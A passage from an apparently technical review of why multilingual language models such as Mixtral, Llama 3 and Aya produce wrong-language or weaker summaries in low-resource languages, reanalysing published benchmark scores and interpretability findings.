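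Mixtral trails Aya-101 by an average of 12.2 points over all 22 test sets, and about half of that gap comes from Mixtral writing in English. But in Latin-script languages, writing in English lowers its score by at most 3 points, even where it trails Aya-101 by 13 or 16. Mixtral's poor scores in Igbo and Scottish Gaelic therefore need another explanation.

The split also depends on what the English outputs would have scored in the right language. If Mixtral's missing Lao summaries had been as good as Aya-101's, writing in English would have lost it 13.3 points instead of 8.6.

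### Where the estimate breaks down

The calculation works poorly for Khmer. It gives Mixtral a T of 20.0, well above Aya-101's 13.77 and also above the 15.02 of Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the prompted models in Khmer. A model that fails on three articles out of four is unlikely to write the best summaries of the fourth. Llama 3, which wrote in English half as often, gets a much more plausible estimate of 14.1.

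The error probably lies in the assumption that wrong-language outputs score zero. If Mixtral's Khmer summaries were only as good as Aya-101's, its English outputs would need an average ROUGE-L of just 2.0 to produce the published 4.77. They could reach that by sharing numbers and names in Latin letters with the Khmer references.

A small error in W changes the estimate a lot when p is small. Raising W from 0 to 2 lowers the Georgian estimate from 19.6 to 13.5, but the Macedonian one only from 8.8 to 8.7. We can therefore be more confident that something other than English output holds Mixtral back in Macedonian than that its Georgian is as good as Aya-101's.

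ROUGE-2 is a better measure for this purpose, because an English response will rarely share two tokens in a row with a Khmer reference. Here is the same estimate for Mixtral on ROUGE-2:

| Language | Published R-2 | Estimated T | Aya-101 R-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4.33 |
| Georgian | 1.54 | 6.3 | 8.97 |
| Macedonian | 4.54 | 4.9 | 8.69 |

The revised Khmer estimate is a third of Aya-101's score, which is more plausible than the earlier estimate of 1.5 times that score. In Georgian, English output now accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, down from nearly all of it. Mixtral is probably weaker than Aya-101 in Georgian, but by much less than the published scores suggest.

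The evidence for Amharic is less clear. On the Amharic part of LR-Sum, the ROUGE-L estimate is 19.7 for Mixtral and 20.3 for Llama 3, against 14.63 for Aya-101. English outputs that score a little above zero could also explain this gap, but Llama 3.3 70B and Aya-Expanse both score above 20 there, so Aya-101 may just do badly on these articles. LR-Sum has only 154 Amharic articles, so chance could affect these scores considerably.

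Palen-Michel and Lignos also define the English share inconsistently. Their description of the method implies that it is the share of summaries written in English, but a table caption refers to summaries "containing English". Under the second definition, a Georgian summary with one English sentence would count as English even though it could still score well, which would make p too low and T too high.

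The published shares also cover only English output. A model that answered a Macedonian article in Bulgarian, Serbian or Russian would have a low English share and a low score, and the calculation would wrongly count the loss as weak writing. Overlong summaries could have the same effect, because the prompt for Mixtral did not ask for short ones. "Weak writing" in Macedonian is therefore whatever loss remains after English output is ruled out, and confirming that the writing is weak would require reading the summaries.

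T may be higher than the score a model would get if it always wrote in the target language. The model may switch to English mostly on the articles it finds hardest, so the ones it summarises in Georgian could be the easy ones.

The problem barely shows up in BERTScore. Mixtral's ROUGE-L in Georgian is 76 per cent below Aya-101's, but its BERTScore is only 8 per cent lower (81.07 against 87.84). If we assume that the two models' Georgian summaries have equal BERTScores, the formula gives Mixtral's English outputs a score of about 79. A BERTScore of 81 looks respectable, so a reader who saw only that number would not guess that three-quarters of the output was in English.

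### An instruction in English

In *BUFFET*, a benchmark of 15 datasets in 54 languages, Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) found that the language of the instruction can determine the language of the summary. They tested ChatGPT on XL-Sum articles, giving it one worked example in the article's language. One run used an English instruction that asked for a one-sentence summary without naming an output language. The other used instructions in the article's language, mostly machine-translated.

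With the English instruction, ChatGPT often wrote a correct summary in English, even though the summary in the worked example was in the article's language. With the translated instruction, it almost always used the article's language, and the average ROUGE-2 rose from 5.4 to 11.4. Asai and colleagues did not see this tendency to answer in English in the other models, such as BLOOMZ.

The averages exaggerate the effect. These are the ROUGE-2 scores they list for ChatGPT:

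| Language | Instruction in English | Instruction in the article's language |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Indonesian | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Turkish | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Persian | – | 20.1 |

The published averages exactly equal each column's total divided by five, so the missing scores seem to have been counted as zero. Across the three languages with scores in both columns, the average rises only from 8.9 to 12.2. The effect is clear in Turkish, weaker in Indonesian and absent in Vietnamese.

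Asai and colleagues did not count the English summaries, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If ChatGPT's Turkish summaries deserve 10.0 and its English ones zero, a score of 2.4 means that about a quarter of the outputs were in Turkish. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for Indonesian. Both figures are upper limits, because an English summary of an Indonesian article does not score zero.

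One of the sample outputs shows why. The reference says, in Indonesian, that Chelsea's manager José Mourinho has given Wayne Rooney 48 hours to decide whether to leave Manchester United. ChatGPT's English version says much the same and shares six of its 23 words with the reference: "Manchester", "United", "Wayne", "Rooney", "Chelsea" and "48". Counting by hand gives these scores for the English version and for the Indonesian one that ChatGPT wrote after the translated instruction:

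| ChatGPT's summary | R-1 | R-2 | R-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| in English | 26.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| in Indonesian | 36.4 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

The English version loses about half of its ROUGE-2 and a larger share of its ROUGE-L, but its scores are still far from zero. Most summaries contain fewer famous names than this one, but two languages that share an alphabet will usually spell some names the same way. A Georgian or Lao reference spells "Rooney" in its own script, so an English summary matches almost nothing. The lowest scores should therefore come from output in both the wrong language and a different script, which is where Palen-Michel and Lignos found them.

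Not every zero in *BUFFET* comes from English output. In Bengali, every model with a listed score gets 0.0, including BLOOMZ, which was trained on XL-Sum itself. A scorer that deletes Bengali letters is a much more likely cause. The same problem may have affected Persian, where several models score exactly 0.0 or 10.0, so ChatGPT's Persian score of 20.1 is weak evidence for any conclusion.

### Scores below 1

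The most extreme scores come from the XL-Sum results of Lai and colleagues, who compared their own models with several others, including two in Meta's LLaMA family. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 has a ROUGE-1 below 1 in 13 of the 45 test sets when the instruction is translated into the article's language. The LLaMA version of Bactrian-X, which its developers trained further on instructions in 52 languages, has a ROUGE-1 below 1 in 23 test sets when the instruction is in English. Neither instruction named the output language.

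The table gives ROUGE-1 for both kinds of instruction, with English first. xLLaMA-100 is the LLaMA-based model of the xLLMs-100 pair.

| Articles in | Llama 2 | Bactrian-X | xLLaMA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.43 / 20.06 | 19.06 / 19.07 | 20.77 / 18.74 |
| Spanish | 6.37 / 7.77 | 3.86 / 17.11 | 21.43 / 22.43 |
| Russian | 5.15 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 6.59 | 14.47 / 16.80 |
| Arabic | 6.98 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 6.68 | 18.06 / 16.25 |
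| Persian | 9.78 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 7.04 | 19.06 / 18.86 |
| Hindi | 8.07 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 11.19 | 20.33 / 18.81 |

xLLaMA-100 scores around 20 in Hindi and Persian on the same test, so the scoring software cannot be the cause of the near-zero scores. Bactrian-X's Hindi score rises from 0.14 to 11.19 when only the language of the instruction changes. It can therefore write some Hindi, and not knowing the language cannot fully explain the near-zero scores.

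Bactrian-X behaves much as ChatGPT did in *BUFFET*. It scores near zero in Hindi, Persian and Arabic when the instruction is in English, and recovers much of the lost score when the instruction is in the article's language. Answering in English would produce this pattern. It would also explain why the Spanish score falls only to 3.86, since Spanish and English share an alphabet and many names.

Llama 2 does the opposite, scoring 8.07 with an English instruction but only 0.10 with a Hindi one. If its Hindi summaries average 8.07 under either instruction, only about one output in 80 was a Hindi summary when the instruction was in Hindi. The rest could be in English or empty, or the model could have misunderstood the request.

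Lai and colleagues say that translating the instruction may produce output that is incorrect or in the wrong language, but they did not measure which occurred on XL-Sum. They counted wrong-language outputs only in translation, where Llama 2 used the wrong language in 17 per cent of translations from English into high-resource languages and 23 per cent into low-resource ones, by their classification for that task. xLLaMA-100 reduced these rates to 3 and 9 per cent. Wrong-language output is a plausible but unchecked explanation for Llama 2's scores on XL-Sum, and it would have to be far more frequent there than in translation to account for them. The evidence for this explanation is somewhat stronger for Bactrian-X, whose scores recover when the instruction changes.

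### Languages missing from the training data

Fine-tuned models can fail in a similar way in a language that their fine-tuning data left out. In the LR-Sum paper, Palen-Michel and Lignos compared an mT5 fine-tuned only on XL-Sum with one fine-tuned on both XL-Sum and LR-Sum. They tested both models on LR-Sum, which includes languages that XL-Sum lacks, such as Georgian, Armenian and Lao. As they expected, the model trained on both datasets did better in those languages. This shows that the missing data matters, but not whether the XL-Sum-only model wrote poor Georgian or didn't write in Georgian.

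*BUFFET* includes a more extreme version of the test. Asai and colleagues fine-tuned a 580-million-parameter mT5 only on English XL-Sum articles, then trained it further on a single article and summary in the test language. The table gives its ROUGE-2 before and after this further training, averaged over three choices of article.

| Language | Trained on English only | After one more example |
|---|---|---|
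| Vietnamese | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| Turkish | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Spanish | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Thai | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Japanese | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Tamil | 0.1 | 10.9 |

One article can't teach a model to write Tamil, but it may well stop the model writing English, or whatever else it was producing. The jump from 0.1 to 10.9 therefore looks more like a change of language than an improvement in writing. However, the table's scores for non-Latin scripts are erratic. BLOOMZ gets a ROUGE-2 of 48.6 in Thai, which is implausibly high for news summaries, so the Tamil and Thai figures can suggest this explanation but not settle it.

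*FormosanBench* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tests models on even lower-resource languages. Amis, Atayal and Paiwan are endangered languages of Taiwan that are unlikely to have much text in any model's training data. The summarisation task uses Wikipedia articles in these languages, with the introduction as the reference summary. The test sets are small, with 41 articles in Amis, 69 in Paiwan and 299 in Atayal. The prompts were in Mandarin, and the models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

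The models did poorly on summarisation, as on every other task, and neither ten worked examples nor fine-tuning helped much. A model might fall back on Mandarin words, much as Mixtral falls back on English, because the instruction is in Mandarin and Mandarin dominates public life in Taiwan. Any Chinese characters it produced would match nothing in an Amis reference, which is in Latin letters.

But the models' BLEU scores were almost zero when they translated the benchmark's sentences from the three languages into Mandarin, which GPT-4o writes fluently. Unless the scorer failed to split Mandarin into words, the models could not understand the sentences they were translating. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A model that cannot read an Amis article would fail to summarise it in any language, so a low ROUGE score in Amis is not by itself evidence of wrong-language output.

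## Why does a model write in the wrong language?

Models often write in the wrong language even when they can write the right one, as Bactrian-X's Hindi scores suggest. The cause depends on whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted. Fine-tuning on English summaries can weaken a model's ability to write other languages, while a prompted model has to infer the output language from the prompt.

### Fine-tuned models that keep writing English

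Labelled summaries are much more plentiful in English than in other languages, so researchers often fine-tuned a multilingual model such as mT5 on English pairs and then applied it to other languages. The model could then summarise a German article in English instead of German. *mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023) calls this "source language hallucination", where the source language is the language of the fine-tuning data.

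In one experiment, a version of mT5 was fine-tuned on XL-Sum articles in Arabic, English, Japanese and Chinese, then used to summarise articles in the dataset's other languages. A language identifier found that only 7 per cent of the summaries were in the article's language. Most of the rest were in one of the four training languages.

A model can even switch languages inside a word. In a test that required copying answers from a German text, a model fine-tuned on English wrote "two" for "zwei". It also turned "mehrere Jahre" (several years) into "more ere Jahre", translating the first piece of "mehrere" and copying the rest.

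Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute this to mT5 using the same parameters for all languages. Fine-tuning adjusts these parameters to make English summaries more likely, and no example in the data requires another language. The model overfits to English and loses some of its ability to write in the others.

The mmT5 model has a small separate module for each language in every layer. These modules total about 14 million parameters per language, alongside 580 million shared parameters. During fine-tuning, the modules stay fixed and only the shared parameters change. To summarise in Tamil, the user switches to the Tamil module.

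At first, only 1 per cent of the summaries were in the right language, because the shared parameters had changed so much during fine-tuning that they no longer fitted the modules. Pfeiffer and colleagues then also kept parts of the decoder (the half of the model that writes the output) fixed. This raised the share to 99 per cent and gave an average ROUGE-2 of 16.1, against 6.0 for the version without modules. Keeping parts of the decoder fixed made no difference in that version, so both the modules and the fixed decoder parts are needed.

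It also needs someone to tell the model which module to use. Prompted LLMs have no such switch.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built the first systematic test of the problem in prompted models. They work at Cohere and included its Command models in the test. The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. None of these languages has as little available text as Khmer or Yoruba.

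The monolingual setting has 2,600 prompts, each written in the language in which the user expects the answer. One asks in Spanish how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water. The cross-lingual setting has 4,500 English prompts that ask for output in another language, such as an essay in Korean on regulating artificial intelligence.

A program called fastText identifies the language of each line longer than four words. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those remaining responses that contain no stray words. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the test looks for English dictionary words. For languages in Latin script, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French sentence. The combined rate is the harmonic mean of the two:

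LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

If 80 of 100 responses pass the line test and 72 of those also pass the word test, LPR is 80 per cent, WPR is 90 per cent (72/80) and LCPR is 84.7 per cent (14,400/170). Only 72 per cent of the responses pass both tests, so LCPR makes the output look better than it is. LCPR is more useful than WPR when a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English. WPR can then be 100 per cent, because it covers only the one Arabic response, but LCPR is 2 per cent.

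The table gives line-level pass rates for models tuned to follow instructions. The Korean and German columns are from the monolingual setting.

| Model | Monolingual average | Korean | German | Cross-lingual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 69.0 |
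| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 64.0 | 98.0 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.4 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 never answered a Korean prompt wholly in Korean, and Llama 3 failed to answer wholly in German on more than two-thirds of the German prompts. A shortage of text can't explain this, because Joshi and colleagues class both Korean and German as high-resource languages. Llama 3.1, released only a few months after Llama 3, answered almost every prompt in the right language in the monolingual setting.

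Difficult prompts produced more errors. GPT-4o's cross-lingual pass rate was about 97 per cent on simple prompts and 82 per cent on complex ones, which often contained several tasks. The complex prompts were also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of prompt length. They cut off every response at 100 tokens, which favours models whose tokenisers split text into small pieces, since these models write fewer words and have fewer chances to make an error.

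A pass rate treats a response with one English line in the same way as a response in five languages. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, therefore propose a measure called language confusion entropy. Let p(x) be the share of the output that a language identifier assigns to language x. Then:

H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x) [expected languages] − Σ p(x) log p(x) [unexpected languages]

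If the expected language is German and the output is 80 per cent German and 20 per cent English, H is 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the other 20 per cent is spread evenly over four languages, H is 0.64. H correlates at −0.83 with the line-level pass rate, so the two mostly rank models and languages the same way.

H is unreliable for a model that always answers in English when German is expected. The share of German is zero, so its logarithm is infinite. If the program skips languages that never occur, H is 0, the same as for a perfect model. Chen and colleagues also count English as an expected language in the cross-lingual setting because the instruction is in English, although an English answer is the most common error there. The pass rates are a safer measure for models that always answer in the wrong language.

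### What newer models still get wrong

Since 2024, the leading models have been much less likely to reply entirely in English to prompts in other languages, but stray words and characters still appear. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models on translation into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one character that did not belong.

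| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

Smaller open models still make these errors too. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a Korean answer by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that contains Ukrainian words. *SASFT* (2025) reports unexpected Chinese in the output of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, most often when prompts are in Thai or Arabic.

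Error rates depend on whether English words count as errors. Korean and Hindi speakers use English abbreviations and technical terms themselves, so Choo and colleagues score their models twice, once ignoring English words and once counting them all.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models with published results on the choice of output language. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *OLA* that both almost always use the right language if the prompt names it. The models' errors come from prompts that mix languages.

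### How one token changes the language

An LLM writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems then use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 75 per cent, and draws one of them at random.

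Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown" and five possible next tokens, including "húli", the Chinese word for "fox". The last two columns show each token's probability after the cut at 75 per cent.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.3 | Probability at T = 1 | Chance at T = 0.3 | Chance at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 77.5% | 36.5% | 100% | 41.8% |
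| dog | 0.20 | 12.4% | 21.0% | 0 | 24.1% |
| cube | −0.10 | 4.6% | 15.6% | 0 | 17.9% |
| húli | −0.20 | 3.3% | 14.1% | 0 | 16.2% |
| after | −0.30 | 2.3% | 12.8% | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.3, "fox" passes the threshold on its own, so the program always picks it. At a temperature of 1, the first three tokens add up to only 73.1 per cent, so the program also considers the fourth, the Chinese word, and picks it about one time in six.

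Marchisio and colleagues call the place where the first wrong-language token appears the "confusion point". They found nine of them in 15 Chinese responses by Command R. The model sampled from an average of 3.56 tokens at these points, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, so the switches happened where it had several plausible ways to continue. At one confusion point, the English word "called" ranked third, with a 22 per cent probability. On a larger set of prompts, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's word-level pass rate, as expected, from 97 per cent to roughly 85 per cent.

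Random sampling can't explain every switch, because about 3 per cent of the responses still had stray English words at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most likely token. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at points where a token from another language was among the candidates. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74 per cent of the time, so always taking the top token would often have produced the error. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29 per cent of the time, so the model nearly always had a usable continuation but scored it too low.

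These two percentages match 80 and 140 cases out of 141, so the sample may have been small. It also covers only one model, on a test chosen to trigger the problem.

Part of the reason for the wrong ranking may lie in how the scores come about. The model's internal state at each step is a list of numbers, or vector, h. Every token i in the vocabulary has a vector e_i, and the token's score is:

z_i = |h| × |e_i| × cos(h, e_i)

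The cosine measures how well the token fits the state, while |e_i| is the length of the token's vector and does not depend on the text. Suppose a Thai token has a cosine of 0.50 and a length of 1.0, and a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.45 and a length of 1.2. The Thai token fits better, but the Chinese token scores higher (0.54|h| against 0.50|h|).

Zhang and colleagues found that token vectors differ in length between languages. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7 per cent of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5 per cent in the vocabulary, compared with 4.6 per cent of Latin-script tokens and 0.14 per cent of tokens from what the researchers call low-resource languages. That last group includes every script except Latin, Chinese and Japanese, so Russian and Korean are in it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Latin-script tokens have the highest share, at 5.95 per cent.

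This fits a Qwen model slipping into Chinese, but it can't explain a switch between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors, or Ukrainian words in a Korean answer, since both of those languages have short ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute only some of the errors to vector length.

### What happens inside Llama 3

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one English word can lead it to write the rest of a response in English. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*. In each faulty response, they found the confusion point, where the model switches to the wrong language, and replaced the token there with the one chosen by a version of the model trained further on multilingual instructions. Llama 3 then wrote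 the rest of the response.

Replacing this token raised the average line-level pass rate on the monolingual prompts from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent. The rate rose from 73 to 94.3 per cent in Spanish and from 8 to 37 per cent in Hindi. The multilingual version reached 96.8 per cent without the replacement. A single token therefore determines the language of many responses, but in Hindi the model usually returned to the wrong language even after the replacement.

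Nie and colleagues also looked at how predictions form inside Llama 3, which processes text in a series of layers. They used TunedLens, a tool that shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped after a given layer, to compare successful and failed responses in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. In the last few layers, target-language tokens overtook the English ones in the successful responses but not in the failed ones.

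Nie and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 works with a largely English representation, converts it into the target language at the end, and writes in the wrong language when this conversion fails. That would explain how a model can understand a Hindi article and still summarise it in English. An incomplete conversion would also explain why Qwen3-8B ranks a token in the right language just below one in the wrong language, although Nie and colleagues did not study that model.

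The components with the most influence on the wrong token were also concentrated in the last layers, and most of them had much less influence in the multilingual version. All this evidence comes from one model whose training centred on English, so it may not apply to models trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

### Which language a model falls back on

English is the usual fallback for Llama models, and the way their developers tuned them to follow instructions seems to be the main cause. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, tends to stay in the language of the prompt. Marchisio and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions on the monolingual prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese:

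| Model | LPR, base version | LPR, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

The Llama models could continue a Korean text in Korean until instruction tuning trained them to answer in English. Command R became better at writing in the right language because its tuning included languages other than English.

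To test this directly, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R and tested it in all 15 languages. English-only tuning lowered its pass rate from 86.2 to 77.8 per cent, and a further round of tuning on English preferences lowered it to 74.3. When they instead mixed 10 per cent of other languages into the first round, the pass rate rose to 98.3. The English-only result resembles that of mT5 after fine-tuning on English. However, the drop is far smaller than in the Llama models, so the amount or kind of tuning that Meta used must matter as well.

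Multilingual tuning did not help when an English prompt asked for output in another language. The cross-lingual pass rate was about 78 per cent, almost the same as with English-only tuning. Here the model needs a different skill, following an English instruction such as "Reply in French".

Other kinds of training can also shift the choice of language. Oh and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1 with tuned ones on prompts that mix Korean and English. Tuning on human preferences and similar data moved the answers towards Korean, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moved them partly back towards English. Zhang and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the second effect, which is that models reason less well in low-resource languages, so training that rewards only correct results favours switching languages.

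The mix of languages in pretraining may determine which language a model falls back on when English is not available. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found this by accident while studying unlearning, or training a model to forget facts. They taught models invented facts about 40 people, such as their jobs and hobbies, in five languages, and then trained the models to make some of the English answers less likely.

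After this, Alibaba's Qwen2 answered almost every question in Chinese, whether the question was in English, German, Korean or Russian. Llama 3.1 answered English questions in Spanish but mostly stayed in the right language otherwise. Llama 2 hardly switched languages.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model can make an English answer less likely by producing the same answer in the language it represents most similarly to English. A model with weak links between languages could not do this, which would explain Llama 2's behaviour. In their measurements, Chinese is closest to English in Qwen2 and Spanish is closest in Llama 3.1, but by small margins. On a scale where 1 means identical, Spanish scores 0.94 in Llama 3.1 and German 0.93, yet the model switched to Spanish and not to German. Qwen2 may instead switch to Chinese because Alibaba trained it on so much Chinese text. The experiment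 does not separate the two explanations, and ordinary users never train a model this way.

Similarity between languages may matter in ordinary use too. Chen and colleagues compared which languages models mix up with several measures of language similarity. The best match was how similarly the languages group meanings under one word (Russian, for example, uses "ruka" for both hand and arm), while family relationship was a poor match. These results help explain which languages get mixed up more than how often it happens.

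### The language of the prompt and the examples

The simplest influence on the output language is whether the prompt names it. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 1,000 XL-Sum articles in each of eight languages. Their normal prompt was in the article's language but did not specify an output language, while their strict prompt specified one. The table gives the percentage of summaries in the wrong language.

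| Language | Language not named | Language named |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.6 | 0.2 |
| Russian | 92.5 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 98.3 | 5.6 |
| Japanese | 98.3 | 4.2 |
| Hindi | 98.5 | 0.4 |
| Chinese | 98.9 | 9.1 |
| Thai | 99.4 | 2.3 |
| Korean | 99.6 | 27.3 |

When the prompt was in one of the seven languages with non-Latin scripts, Llama 3 nearly always wrote the summary in another language, although it could write all seven. Naming the language in the prompt raised ROUGE-2 for Hindi from 0.36 to 16.41. The Japanese figures contain an error, because ROUGE-2 was about 12.5 whether or not the prompt named the language, which is impossible if 98 per cent of the summaries in one run were in another language.

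Naming the language in the prompt was least effective for Korean. Llama 3 still used the wrong language in more than a quarter of Korean cases, so the missing instruction is only part of the problem.

The placement of the language request in the prompt also matters. In the tests by Marchisio and colleagues, Command R passed about 85 per cent of the time when a separate sentence such as "Respond in French" named the language, and 69 per cent when the request was part of a longer sentence.

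Worked examples in the prompt can make a model write in the wrong language less often or more often. The base version of Command R passed only 1.1 per cent of the cross-lingual prompts, because base models often don't follow instructions. Adding five examples raised this to 95 per cent. For the instruction-tuned Command R, one example in another language raised the cross-lingual rate from 68.1 to 82.9 per cent but lowered the monolingual rate from 98.6 to 68.3 per cent.

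*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied the language of the examples more systematically. Six models of up to about 4 billion parameters were given four examples in one language and tested on the same benchmark in another. The models made more errors when the target language used a non-Latin script, but examples in non-Latin scripts led to fewer errors than examples in Latin script. Neither the similarity of the two languages nor the amount of web text in either had a strong effect. English examples may therefore be a poor choice for a model that already tends to answer in English, though nobody has shown this for larger models.

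The newest models seem to rely on superficial cues when the prompt doesn't make clear which language to use. Oh and colleagues put Korean nouns into English questions, such as one about why people do a warm-up set before exercise. Six native speakers of English or Korean helped to decide the right language for the answers, which was English for these questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered in English 21.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4 per cent. With Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 per cent of the time.

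The models in this test were more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, and more likely to answer in Korean when more of the prompt's letters were Korean. When Oh and colleagues asked them to decide on a language before answering, over 92 per cent of the answers were in the language the model had chosen. The models could write both languages, so the errors came from choosing the wrong one. A written rule for choosing the language raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of answering in the right language to 96.5 per cent, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2 to 26.0 per cent.

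Oh and colleagues also used prompts whose instruction and text were in different languages. For tasks such as summarising, the speakers expected the answer in the language of the instruction. By that standard, an English request about an Indonesian article should get an English summary, unless the prompt says otherwise. Lai and colleagues gave models such requests, so some of the near-zero scores they reported may come from models that answered in English, as an English-speaking user would have wanted.

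## Why is the text weaker even in the right language?

Only about 7 per cent of Mixtral's Macedonian summaries were in English, yet its ROUGE-L score in Macedonian was less than half of Aya-101's. Something other than the choice of language must explain gaps like this. The model may identify the right content but fail to express it in the target language. It may have been trained on too little text in that language. Or its tokeniser may split the script into so many tokens that part of the article is cut from the input.

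### Knowing the answer but not the word

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's middle layers work out the answer in a form that depends little on the output language, and its last few layers translate it. On this view, poor text in a low-resource language is mostly a failure of that translation. Nie and colleagues had described how a failed conversion leaves Llama 3 writing in English. In the failure that Bafna, Li and colleagues describe, the model may well switch out of English and still produce the wrong word.

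To look at the middle layers, Bafna and colleagues used a tool called the logit lens. A model normally turns only the output of its last layer into a prediction. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer i:

p_i = softmax(W × norm(h_i))

Here h_i is the vector that layer i produces. The norm function rescales it, the matrix W gives every vocabulary token a score, and softmax turns the scores into the probabilities p_i. The most likely token under p_i is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at layer i.

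The task was to translate single words. The team took 400 English words, split equally between nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and collected translations and synonyms from Google Translate. They then asked the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 to translate these words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, or 108 language pairs.

Suppose the model has to translate the Spanish "gato" into Marathi. If some earlier layer yields "cat", or the right word in any other language except Spanish, the model has solved the task. If the last layer then gives no correct Marathi word, the failure counts as a translation failure. If no earlier layer yields the right word in any language, the model never solved the task. The translation loss proportion (TLP) is the share of all failures that are translation failures:

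TLP = (words solved at some earlier layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

If a model solves 300 of 400 words but gets 160 right at the end, it fails on 240. It had solved 140 of those, so its TLP is 140/240, or 58 per cent. The table gives percentages averaged over the target languages.

| Source language | Aya 23: solved at an earlier layer | Aya 23: TLP | Llama 3.1: right at the end | Llama 3.1: TLP |
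|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6 | 71.6 | 39.8 | 68.0 |
| Hindi | 76.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 | 58.2 |
| Telugu | 25.3 | 17.5 | 31.6 | 52.1 |

Translation failures outnumbered other failures in 65 per cent of the language pairs for Aya 23 and 78 per cent for Llama 3.1. Excluding pairs that translate into English or out of Telugu, the figures rise to 100 and 90 per cent. From Spanish into Marathi, Llama 3.1 had already found the right answer for 91 per cent of the words it got wrong.

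The order in which languages appear across the layers also fits the hypothesis. In both models, about 92 per cent of the correct final answers had appeared at an earlier layer in another language. English accounted for 48.5 per cent of these correct early answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7 per cent in Aya 23, and other high-resource languages made up most of the rest. The target language became dominant in roughly the last four layers.

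This explanation doesn't fully account for Telugu, because Aya 23 worked out the meaning of only a quarter of the Telugu words and so seldom had anything to translate. A model that writes a poor Telugu summary of a Telugu article may also have misread the article.

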